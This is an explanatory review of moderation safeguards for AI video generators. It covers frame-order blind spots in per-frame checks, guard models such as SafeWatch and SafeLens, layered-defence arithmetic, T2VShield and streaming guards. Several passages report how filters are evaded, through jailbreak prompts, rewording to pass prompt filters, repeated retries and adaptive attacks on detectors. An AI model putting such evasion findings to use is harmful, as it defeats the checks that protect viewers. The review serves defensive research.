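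Here $\psi$ converts each frame to numbers and $\Phi$ turns their average into a risk score. The average does not depend on the order of the frames, so $g(V_\pi)=g(V)$. The same equality holds for any other symmetric way of pooling frames.

A calculation must treat early and late frames differently to capture their order. *RESUME* (2026) tests one that multiplies each change between frames by its position in time, then adds the results. Suppose the distance between the two men goes from 0 to 1 to 3. The changes are 1 and 2, and the weighted sum is $1\times1+2\times2=5$. In reverse, the changes are −2 and −1, so the weighted sum is −4, while the average distance stays the same.

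### How often harmful clips get through

In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao and colleagues measured how often a generator produces clips that exploit these weaknesses. They took 52 prompts from the "sequential action" category of Miao and colleagues' benchmark, in which each frame looks innocent but the action does not. From each unmodified prompt, they generated four clips with different seeds using LTX-Video, an open-weight model.

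The per-frame checker was Q16, a classifier of inappropriate images, which ran on 8 of each clip's 97 frames. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that processes the same eight frames in order, classified whether the clip as a whole was harmful. Of the individual clips, 12.5% passed Q16 but were classified as harmful by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For 32.7% of the prompts, this happened with at least one of the four clips.

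These percentages are shares of all clips, including the many that contained no harm, so the checker's miss rate, the share of harmful clips that got through, must be higher. With one seed per prompt, four other generators produced such clips for 29% to 46% of the prompts, compared with 12.5% of clips for LTX-Video.

The 32.7% rate depends on the checker's threshold, which the researchers set using only 30 harmless clips. The rate could be between 27% and 62% across the thresholds that such a small sample allows. Correcting for the judge's mistakes, measured against human verdicts, lowers the 32.7% to 28.5%.

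For 71 prompts in the "coherent contextual" category, where the harm comes from linking separate elements, no clip that counted as harmful passed the checker. This could be because the generator rarely depicted the link, so the result is not evidence that frame checks catch such harm.

A harmful clip can get through because the check skips the harmful frames or because the harm lies in the order of the frames. To tell these apart, Cao and colleagues ran Q16 on all 97 frames of each of the 107 harmful clips that had got through, pooled over four ways of wording the prompts. The full check caught 35 (32.7%), and the other 72 passed on every frame. It caught only 6 of the 26 clips from unmodified prompts.

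Frame order was therefore a bigger problem than skipped frames in this test, as expected, since the prompts were chosen for harm that unfolds over time. Skipped frames would probably account for a much larger share of missed gore or nudity, which a single frame can show.

A better image classifier would help a little. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-VL on single frames from 29 clips that had passed Q16 completely, it flagged 24% of the clips.

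### What people saw in the same clips

The researchers also asked 110 people to rate 61 clips that had passed the eight-frame check, along with 64 harmless ones. Each person saw the clips in only one form.

| What people saw | Would block: clips that passed the checker | Would block: harmless clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills in order | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
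| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

The reversed video moves as smoothly as the original, yet people blocked it even less often than the shuffled one. So difficulty following the flickering, shuffled video can't be the main reason people blocked it less often than the original.

Eight frames from a four-second clip conveyed most of the harm that people saw in the full video, provided the frames were in order. A checker may therefore need only a few frames if it compares them with one another.

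The single-frame result combines two kinds of clip. For clips in which every frame had passed Q16, people blocked 5.4% of the single frames, about the same as for harmless clips. For clips in which at least one frame had failed, they blocked 13.7%.

None of the 61 clips came from the unmodified prompts, because the researchers had not saved those videos. The ratings show that people find harm in clips the checker passes, but they don't measure how often ordinary use produces such clips.

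### Can a detector use the order?

As a remedy, Cao and colleagues tried using their judge as a detector that reads the frames in order. Its AUC for telling the harmful clips from versions of them with the frames shuffled was 0.74, meaning it would score a random harmful clip above a random shuffled one 74% of the time. A full per-frame check scores 0.50, the same as guessing, and people's ratings scored 0.84.

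The researchers call this a proof of concept, partly because the same model had decided which clips were harmful. The task is also artificial, since a service has to tell harmful clips from harmless ones and never receives shuffled ones. The judge flagged none of the 64 harmless clips in the user study, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%, and the clips came from plainly harmless prompts.

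An attacker who knew about the detector could lower its AUC to 0.52, but this made the harm visible in individual frames again, where the per-frame checker could find it. Such attacks still succeeded about 30% of the time against both checks together.

Using an encoder built for video does not necessarily solve the problem. Cao and colleagues tested one, X-CLIP, on 168 real action clips. Its score for how well a video matched a description averaged 0.2429 when the video was in order and 0.2430 when it was shuffled, so the score was no use for detecting order.

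Some encoders distinguish a clip from its reversal better than others. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares each encoder's outputs for the two versions, on a scale where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. VideoPrism scored 0.85 and V-JEPA 2 scored 0.37, so V-JEPA 2 is much more sensitive to the direction of time. A provider should test encoders this way before choosing one.

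Evidence is mixed on whether language models that accept video use the order of its frames. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) found no clear advantage from showing frames in their true order in 38 of 41 comparisons. The base version of Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37% of one set of questions correctly with ordered frames and 40% with shuffled ones. However, *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that the effect of order varies greatly between benchmarks, so some of these questions may not require knowing the order.

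According to *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026), current models use frame order, but they get it more from each frame's position number than from the pictures. An operator who sends frames to such a model as separate images could lose that position information.

A check that considers the order of events, even imperfectly, seems better than one that ignores it. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, image moderators that checked 16 frames per second let through an average of 9.4 harmful frames, compared with 0.9 for a video language model. Still, every detector did worst on harm that depends on the order of events.

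### How the SafeWatch guard works

A guard model is trained to apply a safety policy to other systems' inputs or outputs. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) criticises existing guards for treating video as a series of still images, judging each one separately and then combining the verdicts. Chen and colleagues' SafeWatch instead gives frames from across the video to one language model, which makes a single judgement.

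SafeWatch uses a small network to divide the video into events, then takes one frame from each. Its language model, based on InternVL2-8B, cuts each frame into patches and reads the six safety policies in parallel, as if they all had the same position in the instructions. Models that read a long list of policies in sequence can give some policies more weight because of where they appear in the list.

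SafeWatch then works out which patches matter for which policy. For policy $i$ and patch $j$, the relevance is the policy's share of the attention on that patch:

$$r_i^j=\frac{Q_{\pi_i}K_{v_j}}{\sum_k Q_{\pi_k}K_{v_j}}$$

$Q_{\pi_i}$ represents the policy and $K_{v_j}$ the patch. Suppose a patch shows a raised fist, and the products are 6 for violence, 3 for abuse and 1 for sexual content. Its relevance to those policies is then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For each policy, SafeWatch keeps only the most relevant patches. Discarding up to 90% of the patches lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

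Finally, the model describes the video, marks which policies the video breaks and explains why. The last stage of training used pairs of better and worse answers, partly to reduce false alarms between similar categories such as abuse and violence.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, SafeWatch averaged 72.6% accuracy on real videos and 72.0% on generated ones, compared with 43.4% and 44.8% for GPT-4o. SafeWatch took 3.9 seconds per video, and GPT-4o took 6.3.

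In five older collections of real videos, SafeWatch wrongly flagged about 31 of 118 harmless videos, or 26%. Most of these false alarms were in the two misinformation collections, where it flagged 24 of 62 harmless videos. In the three collections on pornography, violence and crime, it flagged 7 of 56. These counts are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that the researchers report.

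Sampling one frame per event suits long videos better than generated clips. The test videos averaged about a minute and 7.4 events, so SafeWatch sampled a frame roughly every eight seconds. If the network treats a five-second shot of the car park as a single event, the model receives only one frame, which can't show the shove.

### How SafeLens saves time

*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) argues that most videos are easy to classify and need only a quick look. Its guard is based on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model about a quarter the size of SafeWatch's. It reads 2 to 20 frames, at no more than one per second.

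A small classifier, or probe, reads the model's hidden states and gives a probability for each of seven labels (six kinds of harm, plus "safe"). If the highest probability is at least 0.9, SafeLens accepts that label. This takes about 0.04 seconds.

Otherwise, another model writes a caption for each frame. The main model then reasons in words about the frames, the captions and the probe's probabilities before choosing a label. This brings the total time to about 5 seconds. The average over all clips was 1.76 seconds, so about a third must have gone through the slow stage.

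The researchers trained SafeLens on 48,337 videos from the *SafeWatch* dataset. They first removed videos whose labels seemed to make the model worse at classifying a separate set. Training on the remaining videos gave 76.7% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a random selection of the same size.

SafeLens and SafeWatch were tested on the same 535 generated clips, which averaged six seconds. A false alarm here is a harmless clip that a guard labeled harmful.

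| Guard | Average accuracy | False alarms | Violence recognised | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch | 59.5% | 9.2% | 71.1% | 3.9 s in its own tests |
| SafeLens, fast stage only | 73.1% | 12.4% | 64.2% | 0.04 s |
| SafeLens | 76.7% | 20.5% | 65.7% | 1.76 s |

SafeWatch's accuracy in Nahin and colleagues' tests is lower than the 72.0% in its own tests, probably because the two were scored differently. Nahin and colleagues allowed one label per clip and counted harmless clips as a separate category, whereas Chen and colleagues had included harmless clips within the harmful categories. The times come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable.

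The accuracy figures also understate how many harmful clips the guards would stop. If a guard labels a violent clip as abuse, the label counts as an error, but a service would still block the clip.

SafeLens has higher average accuracy than SafeWatch, but it produced more than twice as many false alarms and did slightly worse on violence. SafeLens's slow stage added 3.6 points of accuracy, largely by catching more misinformation and abuse, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 12.4% to 20.5%. An operator who most wants to avoid flagging harmless users might prefer the fast stage alone.

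On the imaginary service with a million requests, of which 1,000 are unsafe, a checker with a false-alarm rate of 20.5% would block about 205,000 harmless clips. SafeWatch, at 9.2%, would block about 92,000. Ordinary clips may be easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test, but even at a tenth of these rates, both checkers would block many more harmless clips than unsafe ones.

SafeLens also gets limited information about movement. At one frame per second, it would sample only about four frames from a clip that people judged using eight stills, and the captions describe each frame separately. The published scores for both guards cover broad categories such as violence, so they do not show how well either guard handles harm that depends on the order of the frames. A simple test would be to shuffle the frames and compare the verdicts.

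### The cost of acting late

An output check can't save the computation used to generate a clip, because it runs only after the clip is finished. Generating even a few seconds of video typically takes a lot of energy and a long time, according to *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025).

False alarms can add much more time than the check itself. Suppose the guard blocks 20.5% of harmless clips, and the service generates a new clip whenever one is blocked. On average, the service generates $1/(1-0.205)=1.26$ clips for each harmless one it delivers. At CogVideoX1.5's speed of 550 seconds per clip, the extra generation takes about 142 seconds per delivered video, around 80 times as long as the SafeLens check.

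If something in the request triggers the false alarm, a retry may trigger it again. Because the result varies with the seed, each retry also gives a harmful request another chance to produce a clip that passes the check. A service therefore has reason to limit automatic retries.

If the filter blocks a finished video and the service doesn't retry, the user gets nothing usable. Zou and colleagues point out that a filter at this stage can't redirect the generator towards a safe version. For example, if a film-maker's clip of a tense argument is blocked because it ends in a shove, the film-maker loses the whole clip, including the opening seconds that were fine.

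A guard that explains its decision, as SafeWatch does, could help the user revise the request. People rated SafeWatch's explanations for generated videos 8.1 out of 10. The user would still have to write a new prompt and wait for another clip.

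## What is gained by joining defences from different stages?

A prompt filter can't catch harm that the generator adds, and a check on the finished video may miss a shove that the prompt stated plainly. Running both should stop more harm than running either one. The size of the gain depends on how often the second safeguard catches what the first one misses.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose a prompt filter misses 20% of harmful cases and an output check misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this multiplication as the claim behind layered defence, and notes that it needs correcting where the layers don't fail independently. In the worst case, every harmful case that gets past the filter also gets past the output check, so the second layer adds nothing and 20% still gets through.

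For anything in between, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula. If the miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between the misses is $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example, a correlation of 0.3 nearly doubles the combined miss rate, from 6% to 11.5%.

Two safeguards can have correlated errors even if they work in different ways, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose half the harmful cases are easy and half are hard. The filter misses 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones, and the output check misses 5% and 55%. The overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, but even if the errors are independent within each half, 10.5% of all harmful cases get past both layers.

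Alotaibi and Ahmed found signs of this in language models. They attacked a model protected by each of seven safeguards in turn and recorded which harmful requests succeeded. Any two safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard also tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Much of the overlap seems to arise because the model complies with some requests more readily than others.

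Estimates of the full stack's performance based on tests of its parts were too optimistic. They understated harm in every comparison precise enough to judge, and they put false refusals at 60% when the actual rate was 83%. An operator therefore has to test the assembled system.

Adding a second layer increases false alarms when either layer can block a request. If each layer wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests, together they block 9.75% if their errors are independent, and 10% if they never wrongly block the same request. On the imaginary service with 999,000 harmless requests, a second layer with independent errors would raise wrongful blocks from 49,950 to about 97,400.

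The operator can avoid this by running the second layer only on what the first one flags, and using the second layer's result as the final decision. If the layers' errors are independent, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First layer alone | 20% | 5% |
| Second layer alone | 30% | 5% |
| Either layer can block | 6% | 9.75% |
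| Both layers must flag | 44% | 0.25% |

The operator can reduce the 44% miss rate by making the first layer far more sensitive, because its false alarms only lead to a second check. If the first layer missed 2% of harmful cases and flagged 30% of harmless ones, the pair would miss 31% of harmful cases and block 1.5% of harmless ones. The pair would catch almost as many harmful cases as the second layer alone, and the second layer would run on only 30% of the harmless traffic.

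### Rewriting the prompt, then checking the video

In T2VShield, the defence that Liang and colleagues built after comparing nine others, either layer can block. It rewrites the prompt, generates a video and checks the result, so it works with closed models. A language model that accepts images, LLaVA in most of the tests, does the rewriting in four steps:

1. Work out what the prompt literally describes and what its author seems to want.
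2. List the words or phrases that create a risk, and choose how to deal with each.
3. Rewrite the prompt by removing, replacing or generalising those parts.
4. Check the new prompt, and refuse the request if it still looks unsafe.

The same model writes the new prompt and judges it in the last step, so that step is not an independent check. If the model misses a risk in the second step, it may well miss it again in the fourth.

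To help the model, T2VShield shows it examples from a collection of 143 safe and 717 harmful videos with their descriptions, all from the *SafeWatch* dataset. The collection is a network in which links join similar examples. The similarity of examples $i$ and $j$ depends mostly on their text:

$$\text{sim}(i,j)=0.7\cos(z_i^{\text{text}},z_j^{\text{text}})+0.3\cos(z_i^{\text{image}},z_j^{\text{image}})$$

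Here $z^{\text{text}}$ represents the description and $z^{\text{image}}$ is an average over four frames. When a prompt arrives, the system looks for harmful examples with similar wording, and favours those with strong links to other harmful examples. For each one, it finds the most similar safe example. For the two men in the car park, it might retrieve a street fight and pair it with a harmless clip of people talking in a street. The pair shows the model what to avoid and what a safe version could look like.

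After generation, T2VShield's detector examines the video at three scales: the whole clip, segments of about 15 frames and segments of about 5 frames, with some overlap. In each segment, an image classifier looks for unsafe frames. Another model describes the segment in words, and text classifiers check the description for violations or evasive language. If any check flags any segment, T2VShield rejects the whole video.

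The short segments make a brief harmful moment less likely to fall between sampled frames, but they also give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. An 81-frame clip has about 24 segments even without overlap. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments and its errors were independent, it would reject about 21% of harmless clips. It would reject fewer if the errors clustered.

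### How well T2VShield worked

The next table gives the ASR on jailbreak prompts. For comparison, it includes the best of the six input-level and output-level defences from the nine-way test.

| Model | No added defence | Best single defence | T2VShield | Harm removed by T2VShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 52.9% | 41.9% | 17.2% | 67% |
| CogVideoX | 55.6% | 44.1% | 22.4% | 60% |
| Pika | 31.3% | 23.3% | 14.7% | 53% |
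| Luma | 28.7% | 21.5% | 14.2% | 51% |
| Kling | 75.5% | 56.6% | 9.1% | 88% |

T2VShield beat every individual external defence on all five models. On 50 harmful descriptions from *SafeWatch*, it cut the attack success rate from 47.8% to 12.3% on CogVideoX and from 49.2% to 16.8% on Open-Sora. T2VShield also retrieves its examples from that dataset, which may have helped.

The result on Kling is surprising because the most harmful of the five models became the safest. One possible reason is that Kling follows prompts closely, which would make it more likely to produce harmful videos from a harmful prompt, but also to follow a safe rewrite of that prompt. The paper does not test this.

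It is also unclear how many of the "safe" outcomes were videos at all. A refused prompt, a rejected video and a harmless video all lower the ASR equally, and Liang and colleagues don't report them separately. They also don't report how often T2VShield refuses harmless prompts. Ordinary videos on Open-Sora kept their quality, with an FVD of 634.5 compared with 639.1 without a defence. But quality scores don't measure over-blocking, and a detector with this many chances to reject a prompt or video especially needs a test for it.

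T2VShield added a moderate delay of 17 seconds per clip. This is over three times as long as a GPT-4o review, but only about 3% of CogVideoX1.5's generation time.

### What each half contributed

Liang and colleagues also tested partial versions of the system.

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Plain rewriting | 51.1% |
| Plain rewriting and the detector | 42.2% |
| Four-step rewriting | 44.7% |
| Four-step rewriting with examples | 29.7% |
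| Four-step rewriting with examples and the detector | 22.4% |

Their table carries the label Open-Sora, but the final 22.4% matches their result for CogVideoX, so the label may be wrong.

Most of the improvement came from defending at the prompt stage. The examples alone lowered the attack success rate by 15 points, while adding the detector to the finished rewriter lowered it by 7. The detector still let through three-quarters of the harmful videos that reached it, so it gives little protection if the rewriting fails.

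The table offers a rough test of whether rewriting and detection fail independently. The detector removed 17% of the harm that remained after plain rewriting and 25% of the harm that remained after full rewriting. If the videos that were still harmful after full rewriting had been unusually hard to detect, the second figure should have been lower. So there is no sign here that the two defences fail on the same cases.

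This evidence is weak, however, because each ASR has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. Another table in the same paper gives 26.3%, not 29.7%, for what appears to be the same rewriting with examples. If 26.3% is the baseline, the detector removed only 15%.

The choice of rewriting model mattered about as much as the detector. The attack success rate was 33.6% with a small Qwen model and below 20% with GPT-4o or DeepSeek. An operator with a limited budget might gain more from a better rewriter than from this output check. Zou and colleagues' results with TrajShield, which only rewrites prompts, also suggest this, though they tested newer models and different prompts.

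A later test found T2VShield less effective. Liang, Qiu and colleagues, whose lead author also led the T2VShield work, measured an ASR of 29.5% on Open-Sora and 34.3% on CogVideo. On both models, T2VShield removed about 45% of the harm, compared with 60% or more in the original tests. Its ASR and GPT-4o score in their main comparison almost exactly match the original figures for rewriting without the detector, so they may have tested only the prompt half, although they describe the defence as including an output check.

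### A prompt check that turns on steering

Input-level and model-level defences can also work together. The detector in *ConceptGuard* compares a prompt and starting image with 200 unsafe concepts. If the highest risk score stays below a threshold, the generator runs normally. Otherwise, the system builds an unsafe subspace from the concepts that matched best and removes the parts of the prompt's embeddings that lie in it, but only during the first steps of generation (13 in the paper's example). An image editor also changes the starting picture to remove the leading concept.

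SAFREE makes a similar change to the embeddings, but the operator has to choose the unsafe concepts in advance. ConceptGuard picks them for each request and leaves the request unchanged if the detector finds nothing. This should reduce side effects on ordinary videos. But both parts have to work, because the steering never starts if the detector misses the risk.

Liang, Qiu and colleagues suggest using an open model's internals to protect a closed one. Their defence, SafeCA, finds the words in a prompt that cause abnormal attention in an open model, and an operator can then remove or reword them before sending the prompt to a closed service. In their example, a beach scene on Sora, the revised prompt produced a less sexualised video. One example can't show how often words that cause abnormal attention in one model also lead to harmful output in another.

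### Checking a video while people watch it

In their study of streamed video, Cao and colleagues measure exposure, the number of harmful frames that reach the viewer before the defence acts:

$$E=\sum_{t=\nu}^{\min(\tau-1,\,N)}h_t$$

The video has $N$ chunks, and chunk $\nu$ is the first harmful one. The defence stops the stream at chunk $\tau$, and $h_t$ is the number of harmful frames in chunk $t$. If the defence never acts, $\tau=N+1$ and the sum runs to the last chunk.

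Self-Forcing, the main generator, makes 81 frames in seven chunks, with 9 frames in the first chunk and 12 in each of the others. If harm starts in the third chunk and the defence stops the stream at the fifth, the viewer sees up to 24 harmful frames. If the defence stops the stream at the third chunk, the viewer sees none, because that chunk never leaves the service.

The most accurate defence in the study is a video language model that checks every chunk before release. To reduce its workload, the researchers added a guard inside the generator. The guard takes the hidden states from the tenth of the generator's 30 blocks, averages them over each latent frame and passes them to a small network that produces a risk score. The generator has already computed those states, so the guard adds only 1.8 milliseconds per chunk.

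If the score is below a threshold, the service releases the chunk. If not, it holds the chunk for about a third of a second while the video model checks it. If the video model also classifies the chunk as harmful, the service stops the stream. Otherwise, it releases the chunk and the stream continues.

The results below cover 374 unsafe requests and 225 harmless ones. "Frames checked" is the average number of frames that the more compute-intensive checker examined per harmless stream.

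| Defence | Harmful frames shown | Frames checked | Harmless streams stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 | 1.8% |
| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 | 0.9% |
| Guard alone | 6.61 | 0 | 4.4% |
| Guard, then image classifiers | 8.26 | 5.1 | 1.3% |
| Guard, then video model | 2.35 | 5.3 | 0.4% |

When the guard chose the chunks, the video model examined a fifteenth as many harmless frames and let through 1.44 more harmful frames per stream. Applying the same effort to random chunks left 37.20 harmful frames, so nearly all the benefit comes from the guard's choice of chunks.

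The combination also had lower exposure and fewer false alarms than the guard alone. A guard that can stop a stream by itself needs a threshold high enough to avoid stopping harmless streams. When the video model checks the guard's alarms, a false alarm causes only a short delay, so the threshold can be much lower. The second checker still has to be good. Replacing the video model with image classifiers raised exposure to 8.26 frames, because harm can depend on the order of the frames.

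When the researchers retrained the same guard from three random starting points, exposure ranged from 3.17 to 4.36 frames, so a typical guard of this design would do somewhat worse than the average of 2.35 frames reported for the combination. The average also combines kinds of harm with different results. For harmful sequences of actions that began immediately, the combination left 3.89 frames of exposure, while running the video model on every chunk left 0.86.

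### Is the saving worth it?

Checking all seven chunks of a harmless stream takes about 2.3 seconds, while generating them takes 13.1 seconds. The guard cuts the average checking time to 0.14 seconds. A small service might accept roughly 17% more processing time to get the lower exposure, while a large one could use the guard so that each copy of the video model covers many more streams.

The operator can also choose a setting in between. When the guard's threshold led to about 20 frames being checked per harmless stream, exposure fell to 1.06. At about 40 frames, exposure matched the result for checking everything.

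The guard reduces the video model's work much less when requests are harmful. On the unsafe streams, the video model examined 21.7 frames on average, compared with 32.6 when it checked every chunk. The larger saving therefore depends on most users being harmless, as they are on most services.

Longer videos increase the risk and make it more important to choose the right frames to check. In a test with 249-frame videos, exposure was 134 frames without a defence. Together, the guard and video model cut this to 8.78 frames while checking 6.7 frames per harmless stream, and to 3.76 while checking 19.7. Random checks at the lower rate left exposure at 116 frames.

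### When two layers share a signal

Stopping a stream spoils it for the viewer, so Cao and colleagues also tried to repair it. When the guard flagged a chunk, the system withheld it, returned to the state before that chunk and generated a replacement while steering the hidden states away from the harmful direction.

The repair lowered the guard's average score from 9.26 to −5.21, and 88% of the interventions brought the stream back below the alarm threshold. But viewers would still have seen 40.74 harmful frames, compared with 46.25 without any defence. The steering direction came from the same hidden states that the guard uses, so the repair changed the guard's score but left most of the harmful content in the video.

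Switching to a safe prompt worked a little better, with exposure at 36.51 frames. Having the video model check each replacement before release reduced exposure to 25.09 frames, still far worse than stopping. A layer that alters the generator needs a check that relies on a different signal.

### Did people agree with the labels?

Because the automatic judge included the video model, 50 people also rated 790 chunks without seeing the prompts or automatic labels. At least three people looked at six still frames from each chunk and rated it safe, arguable or harmful.

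If arguable chunks count as harmful, people confirmed 96.1% of the chunks the judge flagged, and the judge flagged 82.8% of the chunks people considered harmful. If arguable chunks count as safe, the figures are 81.4% and 87.1%. The judge missed some harmful chunks either way, so the true exposure may be higher than the main table shows.

For 70 complete streams, the researchers recalculated exposure from the point where people saw the harm begin. Exposure was 48.6 frames with no defence, 39.1 with random checks, 3.1 with the guard and video model, and 1.2 with every chunk checked. These figures closely match the automatic results, which is good evidence that the ranking is real.

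### Requests that get past the first layer

The unsafe requests in the main test were explicitly harmful, so a prompt filter would have been enough. The guard matters more for requests that get past the filter, but it was less effective on those.

| Type of request | Harmful frames, no defence | With guard and video model | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the harm | 46.25 | 2.35 | 5% |
| Reworded to pass the prompt filter | 14.93 | 2.59 | 17% |
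| Never named the harm | 7.91 | 3.26 | 41% |
| Turns unsafe partway through the video | 10.93 | 6.63 | 61% |

The requests that defeat the filter are also harder for the guard, even though one reads text and the other reads hidden states. Because of this correlation, described at the start of the section, multiplying the guard's 5% miss rate on the first row by the filter's miss rate would greatly overestimate how well the pair works.

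Part of the problem is that the guard was trained on requests that named their harm. When the researchers retrained it on half of the requests that didn't name their harm and tested it on the other half, exposure fell from 3.89 frames to about 2.7, compared with 2.03 when the video model checked every chunk.

Requests that change midway are harder to handle. The generator keeps a memory of earlier chunks, so its hidden states still reflect the harmless opening after the picture has begun to change. The guard therefore reacts too late or not at all, and the combination did only modestly better than random checks, which left 9.66 frames. The video model did not have this problem and left 1.48 frames when it saw every chunk. Since a service knows when a user has changed the prompt, it could send every chunk after the change straight to the video model.

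Retries weaken the defence too. The researchers simulated an attacker who submits the same prompt up to four times and keeps a stream that isn't stopped. Allowing these retries raised total exposure from 2.53 frames to 8.28. With every chunk checked, it rose from 0.91 to 2.34, and with the guard alone it reached 25.27. Limiting retries after a stopped stream would reduce this risk without changing the detectors.

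### Moving the guard to another generator

A guard that reads hidden states could fail on a new generator, as other model-level defences do. Cao and colleagues tested theirs on two new generators. On the first, another version of Self-Forcing, exposure fell from 40.06 frames to 2.17.

The second was LongLive, a separate streaming system with its own weights and a different way of attending to earlier frames. The original guard and threshold cut exposure from 50.99 frames to 2.40, compared with 41.71 for random checks. The guard called the video model slightly more often than intended, at 6.4 frames per harmless stream. With the threshold reset to keep that figure near 5, exposure was 4.23 frames. Retraining the guard on LongLive reduced exposure only to 3.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

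These results are encouraging for an operator who expects regular updates, but all three generators are derived from the smallest Wan2.1 model. A generator with a different architecture may have hidden states of a different size, in which case the guard would need retraining. The video model needs only the decoded frames, so an operator could use it to check every chunk until a new guard was ready.

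## What do commercial services deploy, and how well does it hold?

The guard in the streaming study ran on open models, where researchers could see every part of the system. Outsiders studying a commercial service depend mostly on what the company publishes. OpenAI has published the most detail, but it describes a product the company has withdrawn.

### Which services are still running

OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026 and planned to close the API on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

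Google still sells Veo 3.1, which Google Cloud lists with a retirement date of May 4, 2027 or later. Its consumer app has moved to a newer model, Gemini Omni, according to Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*. In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) announced on November 5 the latest version, which generates clips of up to 15 seconds.

### Safeguards at each stage

The table draws on OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) and Sora 2 card, Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) and Google Cloud's Veo guidelines. The Veo 3 card still matters because Google DeepMind's Veo 3.1 Lite card (2026) refers readers to it for the training data.

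| Stage | Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 | Google's Veo and Gemini Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removed the most explicit and violent material and some hate symbols | Filtered for harmful and explicit material | Filtered videos for safety; for Veo 3, also removed unsafe captions and personal data |
| Prompt | Classifiers, blocklists, a GPT filter and rewriting | Text and image classifiers, blocklists | Filters on text, images and video |
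| Finished video | Image classifiers on one or two frames per second | Checks on frames, scene descriptions and speech | Filters that withhold videos |
| Marks of origin | Signed metadata, visible watermark by default | Signed metadata, moving watermark on downloads | SynthID, an invisible watermark |

The safeguards both companies describe mostly work outside the generator. Apart from filtering the training data, neither company describes changing the generator, for example by erasing a concept, or monitoring its hidden states. Either could be using such methods without publishing them.

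Alibaba's filtering of Wan's training data is no evidence about the filters on its hosted services.

The first Sora had a filter that checked the prompt, any uploaded picture and the output together, so it could in principle catch content that was harmful only in combination. The filter ran during video generation, so it added no waiting time. Sora also rewrote prompts, replacing the names of public figures with general descriptions and changing requests for the style of a living artist.

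OpenAI checked outputs more sparsely, scanning two frames per second for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content. At those rates, a harmful burst lasting a quarter of a second has a 50% or 25% chance, respectively, of including an inspected frame.

Google names deliberate misuse and model failures during innocent use as the two main risks for both Veo 3 and Gemini Omni Flash. The second would include a model adding a shove when the user asked only for an argument in a car park. Google does not publish how often its filters catch either kind.

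### Real people

When Sora 2 launched, OpenAI did not let users generate videos of public figures from text. It allowed videos of other real people only if they had agreed to appear through a feature called cameo, which let them record their own likeness and choose who could use it.

OpenAI later relaxed this restriction. By March 2026, users could upload photos of family and friends after stating that the people in them had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The company applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, which makes sense because the uploader's statement is weaker evidence of consent than a recording by the person shown.

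Google's limits depend partly on the customer. Veo won't generate photorealistic videos of prominent people unless Google has approved the project, or videos of children unless the customer has the right setting or approval. To make an avatar in Gemini Omni, users have to record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. Google has also held back a feature that changes what people say in an existing video.

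### What marks of origin can do

OpenAI used metadata and watermarks, and kept internal search tools that could match a video to Sora. Google puts a SynthID watermark in every Gemini Omni video, and eWeek reports that people can check for it in the Gemini app, Google Search and Chrome.

Visible watermarks and signed metadata don't block a harmful clip, and they help against deception only if viewers see them or check for them. The first Sora let paying users download videos without the visible watermark, because artists had told OpenAI that it got in the way of their work. The signed metadata stayed in the file, but a person scrolling past the video would not notice it.

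### The rates OpenAI published

On about 200 violating requests for nudity or suggestive content, the first Sora's input checks stopped 97.25% and the whole system stopped 97.59%, a difference of about one video. The input checks left only about five requests for the output check to catch, so this is a poor test of the output check.

OpenAI also tested a classifier built to detect children in images. It recognised 97.9% of realistic images of children, but wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 images of realistic adults (2.6%) and 323 of 1,050 images of cartoon or otherwise fictitious children (31%). The policy allowed fictitious children in non-sexual scenes.

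A filter for deceptive election content had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 88.8% on about 500 synthetic prompts. If half of the prompts were harmful, the filter wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a public service would block many harmless videos.

For Sora 2, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts from testers it had hired to attack the system. It ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, then measured how many unsafe videos the production checks stopped and how many harmless ones they allowed. The last column below gives the ASR that Zou and colleagues measured on Sora 2, without applying their own defence, in the closest category of their benchmark.

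| OpenAI's category | Unsafe stopped | Harmless allowed | ASR in the outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 96% (pornography) |
| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | No close match |
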